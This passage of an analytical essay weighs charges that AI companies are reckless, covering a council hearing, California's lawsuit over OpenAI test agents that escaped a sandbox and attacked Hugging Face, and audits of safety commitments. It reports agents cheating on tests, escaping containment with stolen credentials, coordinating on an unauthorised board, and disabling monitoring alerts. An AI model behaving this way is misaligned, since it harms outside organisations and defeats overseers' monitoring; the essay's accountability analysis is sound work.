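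Kokotajlo testified that the companies are poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse at it, and that their fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". He also said OpenAI had taken days to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". When Julie Menin, the council's speaker, raised the race with China, he answered that the companies were building another adversary at home, misaligned AI.

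Turner's most specific allegation was that Google signed a deal with the Pentagon while senior policy staff were still reviewing contract terms and oversight measures he had proposed. He said he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of them to try to stop the deal. If that is accurate, Google ignored a precaution that would have delayed it by a few weeks. But signing without his terms doesn't show that Google accepted a known danger, and it may have had other safeguards in mind.

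Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reported that the companies' witnesses testified under oath. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. Musk's SpaceXAI ignored its subpoena and sent nobody, and none of the other companies sent its chief executive.

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know the chance of catastrophe and that it didn't matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control, according to The Indian Express. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous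 abilities, said the company had to "work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks. Alice Friend of Google called for a comprehensive federal framework and said anything illegal without AI is still illegal with it. Menin called the witnesses' failure to quantify the risk "troubling at best".

Experts disagree so widely that an honest witness could hardly have given Menin a number. Dwyer's answer was better than Menin allowed, because it set a demanding standard that outsiders can apply to OpenAI's conduct. If even a 1% chance is unacceptable, OpenAI can't defend its next model by pointing to cures for disease, and has to show that the model's own risk is far below 1%. Dwyer's oath adds little weight to the standard, because she would not have committed perjury if OpenAI later ignored the principle she stated.

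### Hearing mostly from those who left

All three researchers who called the companies dangerous had left them, and people who leave are more likely to be alarmed than people who stay. This kind of selection can have a strong effect. Before the Harvard event began, audience members, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, gave an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. A council that hears from people who gave up their careers over AI's dangers should expect answers at least as pessimistic.

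Palisade Research admits that its interviews with insiders have the same difficulty. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews.

But the employees who stay at a leading laboratory are a selected group, since most of those who think their work indefensible have left. Those who remain also have salaries and shares to protect. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. Warnings from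 current employees are harder to dismiss when they are made despite these pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a letter that called for ways to slow automated AI development.

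Coxon is also a less predictable critic than he seems, because his job was to make models more capable rather than to worry about them. He spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

Selection distorts opinions more than facts. A random sample of staff would have given the council lower probabilities, so Turner's one in three is weak evidence of what his former colleagues think. But Coxon's and Kokotajlo's feelings about their former employers don't affect whether engineers still check AI-written code, or how long OpenAI took to notice that its agents had escaped. Investigators can verify both against the companies' own records.

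## The Hugging Face attack and California's case against OpenAI

The best test of the recklessness charge so far is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack harmed an actual company, so people can judge OpenAI's conduct without estimating the odds of human extinction. That judgment depends mostly on what OpenAI knew before its agents escaped.

### What happened in July

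Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. City & State PA (2026) reported that the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Developers run such tests to learn what a criminal could do with a model, so they leave out the protections that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Public safety then depends on the sandbox, a closed test environment meant to keep the models off the internet.

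On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in, published its own. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which OpenAI dated to 11–13 July. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, puts the number of hostile actions at roughly 17,600.

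The agents seem to have been cheating on their test. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face said that the agents got into five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

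Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. It disclosed the attack promptly but was very slow to detect it. Hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, and OpenAI took another week to understand what they had done.

METR's report is the best outside account of the attack, although METR depended on OpenAI for access. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI disputes. If he is right, METR may have had a harder time getting the information it needed than its report suggests.

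### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua. He sued less than seven weeks later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, along with up to 100 other defendants whom the state may identify later. It names no executive, whereas Florida's lawsuit names Altman. Even a complete victory for California would therefore leave open which of OpenAI's leaders, if any, had behaved badly.

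The state makes two legal claims. The first relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they hurt a competitor. California says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state must show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to do so.

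The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. Courts have applied the idea to polluted rivers and blocked roads. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that careless testing could harm companies, government bodies and people online more than it benefits society. This reasoning is similar to the Learned Hand test for negligence, which weighs the burden of taking precautions against the likelihood and severity of the harm they would prevent.

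The nuisance claim may require more proof of what OpenAI knew. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three paint companies because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could argue that the state must prove the same kind of knowledge here. If a judge agreed and California still won, the ruling would establish much of the awareness that recklessness requires. A win on the first claim alone would be little evidence of that awareness.

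California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits it made from them and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations, and the parties will probably fight hard over that. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled Californians instead, they would owe $5 billion.

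Court orders could still matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks the case might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. Myrow warned that this will happen only if the parties don't settle first.

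### What the state says OpenAI did

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It says OpenAI publicly promised strict control and constant oversight of these tests. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint also says OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

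California's most important allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Ignoring the signs, for example if an engineer reported them to a manager and got no response, would suggest recklessness, while missing them because nobody read a log would suggest negligence. California has not committed to either version.

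Bonta has since chosen the harsher one. He wrote in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A newsletter is not evidence, and Bonta didn't say who had seen the flags. OpenAI's formal answer in court was not due for several weeks, because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

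The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. IBTimes UK points out that the larger number comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that visited a forbidden website and one that broke into a company could both count as a loss of control.

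A company may have good reasons not to publish every minor incident, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgment of which ones were minor without details of the other 50 or so. When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters even more, but the complaint's opening summary gives only the total. If managers knew about 30 of them before July, they knew that their containment often failed. If OpenAI found nearly all of them afterwards, while searching old records, it had overlooked them when they happened.

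The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can meet with investigators without giving them the documents they want. Lawyers often advise clients who expect a lawsuit to be reluctant to hand over documents, though this may look suspicious.

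California makes all its factual allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client believes but does not know first-hand. The state sued before it had seen most of OpenAI's internal records, so it had to rely heavily on OpenAI's published reports and the company's answers to investigators. The complaint is therefore much stronger on what went wrong than on who knew about it.

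### What OpenAI knew beforehand

California needs to show that OpenAI knew both that its models were dangerous and that its sandbox or monitoring might fail. Similarly, a zookeeper who knows that a tiger is dangerous is reckless if he opens the zoo after being told that the lock on its cage is broken, but not if he reasonably believes the cage will hold.

OpenAI knew about the danger. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models might be able to break into well-defended systems, and it was running the July test to measure that ability. The complaint adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is weaker evidence, because early warnings, such as a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI helped write, were mainly about people using AI as a weapon, not about agents attacking a company to improve their own test scores.

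A better precedent came from one of OpenAI's own tests. In September 2024 the company reported that it had given o1, a much weaker model, a hacking exercise whose target failed to start. The model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's setup of the test system to reach a part of it outside the exercise, and got the answer from there. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed elements of power-seeking. So almost two years before the July attack, OpenAI knew that a model might go outside its exercise to get a better result, and that its test systems could contain mistakes.

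The o1 incident stayed inside OpenAI's systems and hurt nobody. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had good reason to call the July attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted by CBS News, because an attack by hundreds of agents working together was new. But a company doesn't have to foresee the details of an accident to be negligent, only the general kind of harm, and OpenAI had already seen a small version of this problem with o1. The attack was foreseeable enough to call for very good containment, though "entirely foreseeable" is too strong.

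It is less clear what OpenAI knew about its containment. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that after the attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. This is the most damaging fact that doesn't depend on the state's allegations. If the researchers had said so before July and managers had put off the work, OpenAI went ahead knowing that a precaution was missing. But the researchers may have reached that view only in hindsight, while studying the attack. NPR's wording fits either version, and a dated memo or message could show which is true.

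OpenAI can't avoid liability simply because it didn't check what its agents were doing. American law generally treats deliberately avoiding knowledge much like having it, so a company that switched off monitoring because it expected bad news would be no better off than one that read the alerts. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. Ordinary neglect is at least as likely, because monitoring thousands of agents is hard and competes with other projects for engineers.

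### Has California singled OpenAI out?

OpenAI's main public reply is that the lawsuit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

His claim about the other laboratories is true if the challenge is misalignment in general. Google DeepMind, for example, added the risk of models that resist human control to its safety framework in September 2025. But a company can identify that risk without letting its agents break into someone else's computers. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta found their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, but it lists no such break-in by Google's systems. Google may have tested less, been luckier or looked less hard, so this doesn't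 prove that it was more careful, but it does make Google a poor example for OpenAI to use.

Anthropic is a much better one. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had configured wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April. One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

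NPR's account suggests that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, found its own breaches rather than learning of them from a victim. But Anthropic took at least three months to disclose the earliest one, while OpenAI made its announcement eight days after the Hugging Face attack ended. The timing also suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records. Afterwards Anthropic stopped its outside cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On the public facts, Anthropic was probably negligent too, because it had set up its tests wrongly and overlooked the consequences since April. However, it described badly configured tests, not hundreds of agents coordinating an attack.

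Meta also says it found its break-in itself. NPR gives no dates for the break-in and doesn't say what Meta changed. Its report therefore supports OpenAI's claim that others have the problem, but doesn't show whether Meta handled it better.

OpenAI's other incidents make the comparison less flattering. The complaint says that in June one of its agents hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. IBTimes UK reports that the agent reached non-public data, which could mean anything from unpublished tables to patients' records. Pusateri's statement that nothing else was as severe is reasonable if severity means scale, since hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Australian government might measure severity differently.

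According to the complaint, OpenAI and outsiders identified several attacks only after the one on Hugging Face, including attacks on databases of foreign health information. If the Australian portal is one of them, the break-in went unrecognised for at least a couple of weeks and possibly much longer. Had OpenAI noticed it in June, it would have known that its agents could reach the internet and enter other people's systems, and might have stopped the July test. The missed break-in is good evidence that the monitoring was poor. But it also weakens the charge of recklessness, because OpenAI cannot have consciously disregarded a warning that nobody noticed.

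Even if every laboratory had the same problem, OpenAI would still be responsible for its own conduct. In his tugboat ruling, Hand rejected the excuse that a whole industry had skipped a precaution. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier AI developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. If these methods are common, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but the methods may still be inadequate.

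Bonta also had reasons to start with OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest known case, OpenAI is based in California, and the state says the company withheld information. His department said in a press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also watching whether the wider AI industry obeys California law. If Bonta finds similar failures at Anthropic and does nothing, OpenAI's complaint will look much more credible.

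One part of that complaint already deserves sympathy, because much of California's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. A company that had kept quiet might have been harder to sue. Punishing the company that discloses the most would encourage others to share less. The state can avoid this by pursuing companies for poor containment and misleading promises, not for the number of incidents they report, and by making sure that penalties for companies that stay silent are at least as heavy as those for companies that disclose.

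### Negligent, reckless or neither

The case for negligence is strong even without California's disputed claims. OpenAI knew that its models could hack and might go beyond the exercise, and it removed the usual protections for the test. It therefore needed a secure sandbox and close monitoring, but the sandbox failed and another company had to find the attack.

OpenAI could fairly defend the escape by saying that a previously unknown flaw can defeat a carefully built sandbox, but that would not excuse the week it took to connect the attack with its own agents. Testing a model's hacking ability is worthwhile, because a developer that never checks may release something worse. That does not justify running the test without adequate monitoring.

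The changes OpenAI announced afterwards also suggest that better precautions were feasible. They include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. California's rules of evidence would normally stop a court from treating such changes as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things after an accident. Readers can still consider them as evidence, though the need for a precaution is easier to see after an accident. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes OpenAI's description of the attack as evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". With that wording, OpenAI comes close to conceding that its safeguards were inadequate.

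Proving recklessness would require evidence that someone with the power to stop the test knew the containment or monitoring was inadequate and went ahead anyway. The public record doesn't yet contain that evidence, though it includes several facts that could lead to it.

| Claim | Who supports it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and METR | The containment failed |
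| OpenAI did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers thought important | OpenAI, according to NPR | Negligence, or recklessness if managers had heard this before July |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California, which says OpenAI admitted it | Recklessness if managers knew of many cases before July and changed little |
| Signs of escape appeared in the weeks before the attack | California | Negligence if staff missed them, recklessness if managers ignored them |
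| OpenAI did not carry out the monitoring in its own framework | California | A broken promise, and recklessness if managers knew the danger this created |
| A culture of growth caused the attack | California | A motive for cutting corners, but not knowledge of the risk |

After OpenAI publicly disclosed on 21 July what its agents had done, it could no longer say it didn't know they might escape and attack outsiders. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then briefly paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI found in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also reported that a month later OpenAI's researchers reported that more capable models are harder to supervise.

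None of this can prove what OpenAI knew in early July, but it raises the standard for the company's conduct afterwards. Morgan Dwyer, one of OpenAI's policy heads, told New York's council that a developer needs a strong case for human control before training. If agents from a later run break into another company, OpenAI will have to produce that case.

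## What the companies promised, and how outside audits score them

California says OpenAI failed to carry out monitoring that its own safety framework called for. If that is true, OpenAI broke a promise, and would have done so even if its agents had never escaped. AI companies have made dozens of safety promises since 2023. Outsiders can check some of them, but others are so vague that a company could hardly break them.

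### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is checkable if it specifies an act and when the company must do it, and if outsiders can find out whether the company did it. A single act, such as publishing a policy, can have a deadline. An ongoing duty needs a triggering event instead, such as the release of a new model. "We take safety seriously" specifies no act or time, so outsiders have nothing to check. "On the day we release a model, we will publish the results of our tests for biological-weapons risk" specifies both, and anyone could check online whether the company published the results.

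The public can't always check whether a company has kept a promise, even a precise one. If a company promises that only certain staff can copy its models, its security team will know whether that's true, but its customers won't. An auditor could check for them, though an auditor the company can fire at any time may be slow to report bad news.

Checkable promises aren't necessarily valuable. A company could promise a safety newsletter every Tuesday, never miss an issue and make nobody safer.

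### From the White House commitments to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI is not among the 16. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

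Some of these commitments name a specific act, such as offering rewards for finding flaws, while others are as general as "protecting children". The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it excluded a new model that only equalled GPT-4. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best. Verification was the biggest gap. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody was responsible for monitoring the companies, and that only the commitment on public reporting required them to tell the public anything.

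The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were easier to check. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the strongest clause, in which the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so outsiders can easily check only whether it published a framework.

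Twelve companies had published these frameworks by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The frameworks consist mainly of conditional promises that if a model can do X, the company will take precaution Y. The Future of Life Institute found that few of the thresholds that trigger these precautions include numbers. A threshold such as "significant help to a novice making a biological weapon" would let the company decide what counts as significant.

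The frameworks also differ in who can enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind's framework does not provide for internal or external audits. Anthropic's framework commits the company to letting third parties review its risk reports and check whether it followed its own procedures. Several companies have since weakened their promises to pause, while California and New York have passed laws that make parts of the frameworks binding.

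On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The lack of an outside auditor was the most obvious gap in the 2023 commitments. The new auditor's value will depend on who appoints it, what it is allowed to see and whether it can publish its findings. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo reported in October that he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

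Government oversight can still leave the public unable to check what companies do. The White House drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models to support an executive order of 2 June 2026, but kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a test for weapons-making ability, because they could help someone make a weapon. They have much less reason to hide the rules of the review, and the public needs to know what a company agreed to before it can tell whether the company kept the agreement.

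| Promise | Named act | Deadline or trigger | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Definite for some, such as rewards for reporting flaws; vague for others, such as protecting children | A new model more powerful than earlier ones | The public, but only where companies publish evidence |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a framework, set thresholds, and hold back models that cross them | February 2025 for the framework; the company's own thresholds for the rest | Anyone can check publication; the company judges the thresholds |
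| Companies' safety frameworks | Test for listed dangers and add safeguards | Mostly thresholds without numbers | Mainly the company, with some outside review at Anthropic |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None in press accounts | The auditor and whoever oversees the accord |

### Turning a promise into a score

Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published the most thorough audit of the White House commitments in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of each promise. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently assigned each score, and all four discussed any disagreements.

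The commitment to protect model weights shows how this worked. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. The researchers drew three indicators from this commitment:

| What the company promised | What it had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Protection specific to the weights, beyond ordinary cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
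| To run "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers its models or AI services | Anthropic |
| To limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | A restriction on access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, scoring 67%. The average for all 16 companies was 17% in the researchers' summary, but 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The researchers gave it full marks in the detailed results because they didn't consider it a frontier developer, so it had no frontier weights to protect. Counting it as zero brings the average down to 17%. Either figure is poor, and it was the lowest average for any of the eight commitments.

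The mean score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13% (four indicators), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

The 53% figure is a poor guide to the companies that critics call reckless, because it includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce that don't compete to build the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies most often accused of breaking their promises, averaged 77%. By this measure, they had published more evidence of keeping their promises than most of the other companies had.

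### A zero is not proof of a broken promise

A company got a zero if the researchers found no relevant document, or found one that didn't show enough, so it could get a zero for a promise it had kept in full. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It still got a zero for internal red-teaming because it hadn't shown that the exercises covered the risks named in the commitment. Anthropic described tools for managing access to its systems but didn't say that they restricted access to model weights, so it got a zero for that commitment.

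It is also reasonable for companies to withhold some details, since explaining exactly how they guard their weights would help people who want to steal them. Meta, which scored zero on all three weight indicators, has a different excuse because it let anyone download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers assessed it. Meta still had to guard those weights before release, but a thief had much less reason to steal them.

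Security explains only some of the missing evidence. Half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and such a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Anthropic has also published a page that matches each of its promises to what it has done, which shows that a company can account for itself without giving away secrets. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. That would let readers distinguish a company that had done nothing from one that hadn't disclosed what it had done.

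A "yes" can be misleading too, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction without subtracting points for steps in the wrong one. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers thought that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child abuse material.

The small gaps between companies mean little. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 verdicts, so about a quarter depended on how they read the promise or the evidence. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator. Anthropic also got four points on indicators about marking AI-generated sound and pictures because it made no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 77%, the same as Google.

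### Missing frameworks and late reports

The Seoul promise to publish a framework avoids most of these difficulties, because the companies promised publication itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai. The deadline had passed in February 2025, so these are clear breaches. As of June 2026, Z.ai and the French signatory Mistral still had not published a framework.

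DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud hadn't published frameworks either, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise made there. Their customers are no safer for that. The Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Mistral an F on safety frameworks, although only Mistral had broken a promise made in Seoul. Equal grades are fair as a measure of safety, but they don't show whether a company kept its promises.

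xAI published a draft framework for the Paris summit and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 and published the final version that August. A late framework is a much smaller failure than a missing one, but xAI had chosen the date itself.

Safety reports on individual models are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a brief safety report about three weeks later. A fuller one followed at the end of April. Google had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models, but had set no deadline. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The delay made the report less useful, since people were already using the model and calling it experimental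 didn't protect them, but it is hard to call the delay a breach of the White House promise.

xAI waited longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all, and published one about six weeks later. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher, called the launch reckless, though his employer competes with xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. Since xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments, it had made no promise there to publish them. It had promised in Seoul to be open about how it managed risks, and releasing its most powerful model without any report fits badly with that.

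### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on how safely they act, whether or not they promised to act that way. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. The Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered.

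Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

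| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

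The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The Institute calls OpenAI's score a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in December 2025 may therefore reflect only a tiny change.

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to come from rounding. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found that xAI's framework didn't tie crossing a threshold to any decision about release.

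### Why everyone did badly on existential safety

Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored higher than the others because they do relevant research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Without its existential safety score, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B-.

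The reviewers can fairly mark down Anthropic and OpenAI for lacking a way to control superintelligence, even though nobody has one, because both companies are pushing towards systems that improve themselves. A company that wasn't trying to build superintelligence could reasonably object that it was being marked down for the state of the science. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is close to what the reviewers had concluded. An F means less for Mistral, whose models are further from the frontier, though the reviewers also faulted its leaders for dismissing the danger.

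The reviewers also disputed whether the companies' favourite methods could work. Anthropic and others study a model's internal workings to spot dangerous behaviour, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Detection would still be useful as a warning.

### How much the publisher's views matter

The Institute isn't neutral. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that it recruited celebrities and politicians to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wants "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines in the United States, and low grades help him argue for such a regulator. The Institute also chose the reviewers, including Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, and keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't see whether one harsh reviewer lowered an average.

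Two of the 37 indicators are especially questionable. One rewards companies for answering the Institute's survey, and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. A company can reject the ban, even mistakenly, without being careless. The survey indicator is easier to defend because answering questions is a form of openness, though a company can be open without helping this organisation.

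These two indicators can't have changed the results much. They belong to an area with ten indicators, so if a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the pair would make up a fifth of that area's grade. The area is one of six, which brings the pair's share of the overall grade to about 3%, or at most 0.14 points. That is too little to explain Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, and no chief executive of a leading American company signed the statement. The pair could explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while neither is true of Alibaba Cloud.

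The survey may have had a larger indirect effect, because companies' answers also served as evidence in other areas, such as the details Meta and Google DeepMind gave of their whistleblowing policies. Meta, the only American company that didn't answer the previous edition's survey, rose from sixth to fourth when it answered this one. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. But the reviewers also had better reasons to change both companies' grades. Meta published a more detailed framework, and xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly produced sexualised images of minors on a large scale.

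A more serious weakness is that the Institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, as it admits. It had to take Anthropic's and Meta's word that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice. OpenAI got the top marks for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. Weeks later, agents in one of its tests attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had judged how thoroughly OpenAI looked for dangerous abilities, but they had little way of knowing whether it could contain the models during the tests.

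### Where the two audits disagree

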